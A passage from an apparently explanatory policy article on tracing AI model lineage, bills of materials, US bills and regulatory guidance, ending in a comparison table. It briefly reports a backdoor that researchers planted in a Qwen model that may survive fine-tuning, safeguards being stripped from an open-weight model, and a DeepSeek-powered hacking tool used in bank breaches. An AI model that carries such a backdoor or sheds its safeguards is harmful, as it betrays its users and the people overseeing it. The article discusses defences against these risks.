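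The designers of a bill of materials would also have to decide how much of a model's history to record. Anyone drafting a ban on "Chinese-developed" models must specify whether it also covers NVIDIA's Qwen-based Nemotron models or only models that a Chinese company trained from start to finish. A bill of materials can instead list every known ancestor and let each buyer decide which ones matter.

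### How specific is the risk?

Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about the specific risks of using these models. The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect problems in a Chinese model. Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system, and that organisations should allow for it regardless of where a model was made. He adds that the companies in the inquiry already seem to do so. DoorDash, for instance, treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks model files against cryptographic hashes.

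The foreword describes concrete dangers, but tracing would do little about most of them. It cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions where, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars. In both cases the attacker chooses the model deliberately, so a bank with a perfect inventory of its own models would be just as exposed.

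Tracing a model's lineage helps with flaws that a derived model inherits from its parent, such as the kind of backdoor that ProjectDiscovery's researchers planted in a Qwen model. A backdoor may survive fine-tuning, so a company that found one in a base model would need lineage records to identify and warn everyone who used a model derived from it.

Licences are a more ordinary reason to record a model's lineage. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that didn't know which base model its supplier had used could miss such a condition. This argument and the one about inherited flaws also apply to models from other countries, so Uren's criticism weakens the case for singling out Chinese models more than the case for recording lineage.

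Hash checks like DoorDash's would not catch an inherited flaw, because it would already be in the file that the company approved.

### Bills that depend on model identity

Congress is considering two bills that would depend on reliably identifying AI models. The CHINA FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It was introduced in the House on 1 October and is before a committee. To apply it, an official buying an AI product would have to know the model's lineage, and for a closed product would have to rely on the seller's word.

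The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers of certain powerful models to give the National Security Agency access before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The review would normally last 30 days. Its findings would apply to the version the agency examined, so the government, like the benefits auditor, would have to establish whether that version was the one in use. It could record a hash of the reviewed weights, but it would need attested hardware or a similar technique to confirm that customers' answers came from them. It would also have to decide whether a quantized copy counts as a substantial modification, much as buyers have to decide what counts as a material change.

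### How far the official documents reach

Two other US efforts address the problem from the perspective of the organisation that uses a model. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in 2026. Banks have traditionally controlled this risk by keeping an inventory of their models and having independent staff validate each one. Validating a hosted model is only useful while the provider keeps serving the validated configuration.

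The bills of materials can be checked field by field, and they clearly do not cover individual outputs. It is less certain how far the NIST profile, the bank guidance and current work in the UK, the EU and Singapore go towards identifying weights, but none of it has produced an accepted standard for proving which weights ran. The table adds GSA's contract clause and the EU AI Act's logging rules for comparison.

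| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it identifies | Does it reach single outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements for AI | Voluntary guidance | Models and their lineage, and files where the author has them | No |
| CISA's general minimum elements | Voluntary guidance | Software components and their files | No |
| House chairmen's report | Recommendations | Chiefly the origin of models | Its argument for tracing concerns origins, not outputs |
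| CHINA FIREWALL Act | Bill in committee | Chinese-developed open-weight models, and software that relies on them | MeriTalk mentions no such duty |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in committee | Models submitted for government review | MeriTalk mentions no such duty |
| GSA contract clause | In force for new solicitations | Models that a contractor adds or replaces | Partly, through summaries of recorded steps |
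| EU AI Act logging rules | Apply from December 2027 to new systems like the agency's | Events in a high-risk system, with no explicit duty to record the model version | Only if the log happens to name the model |
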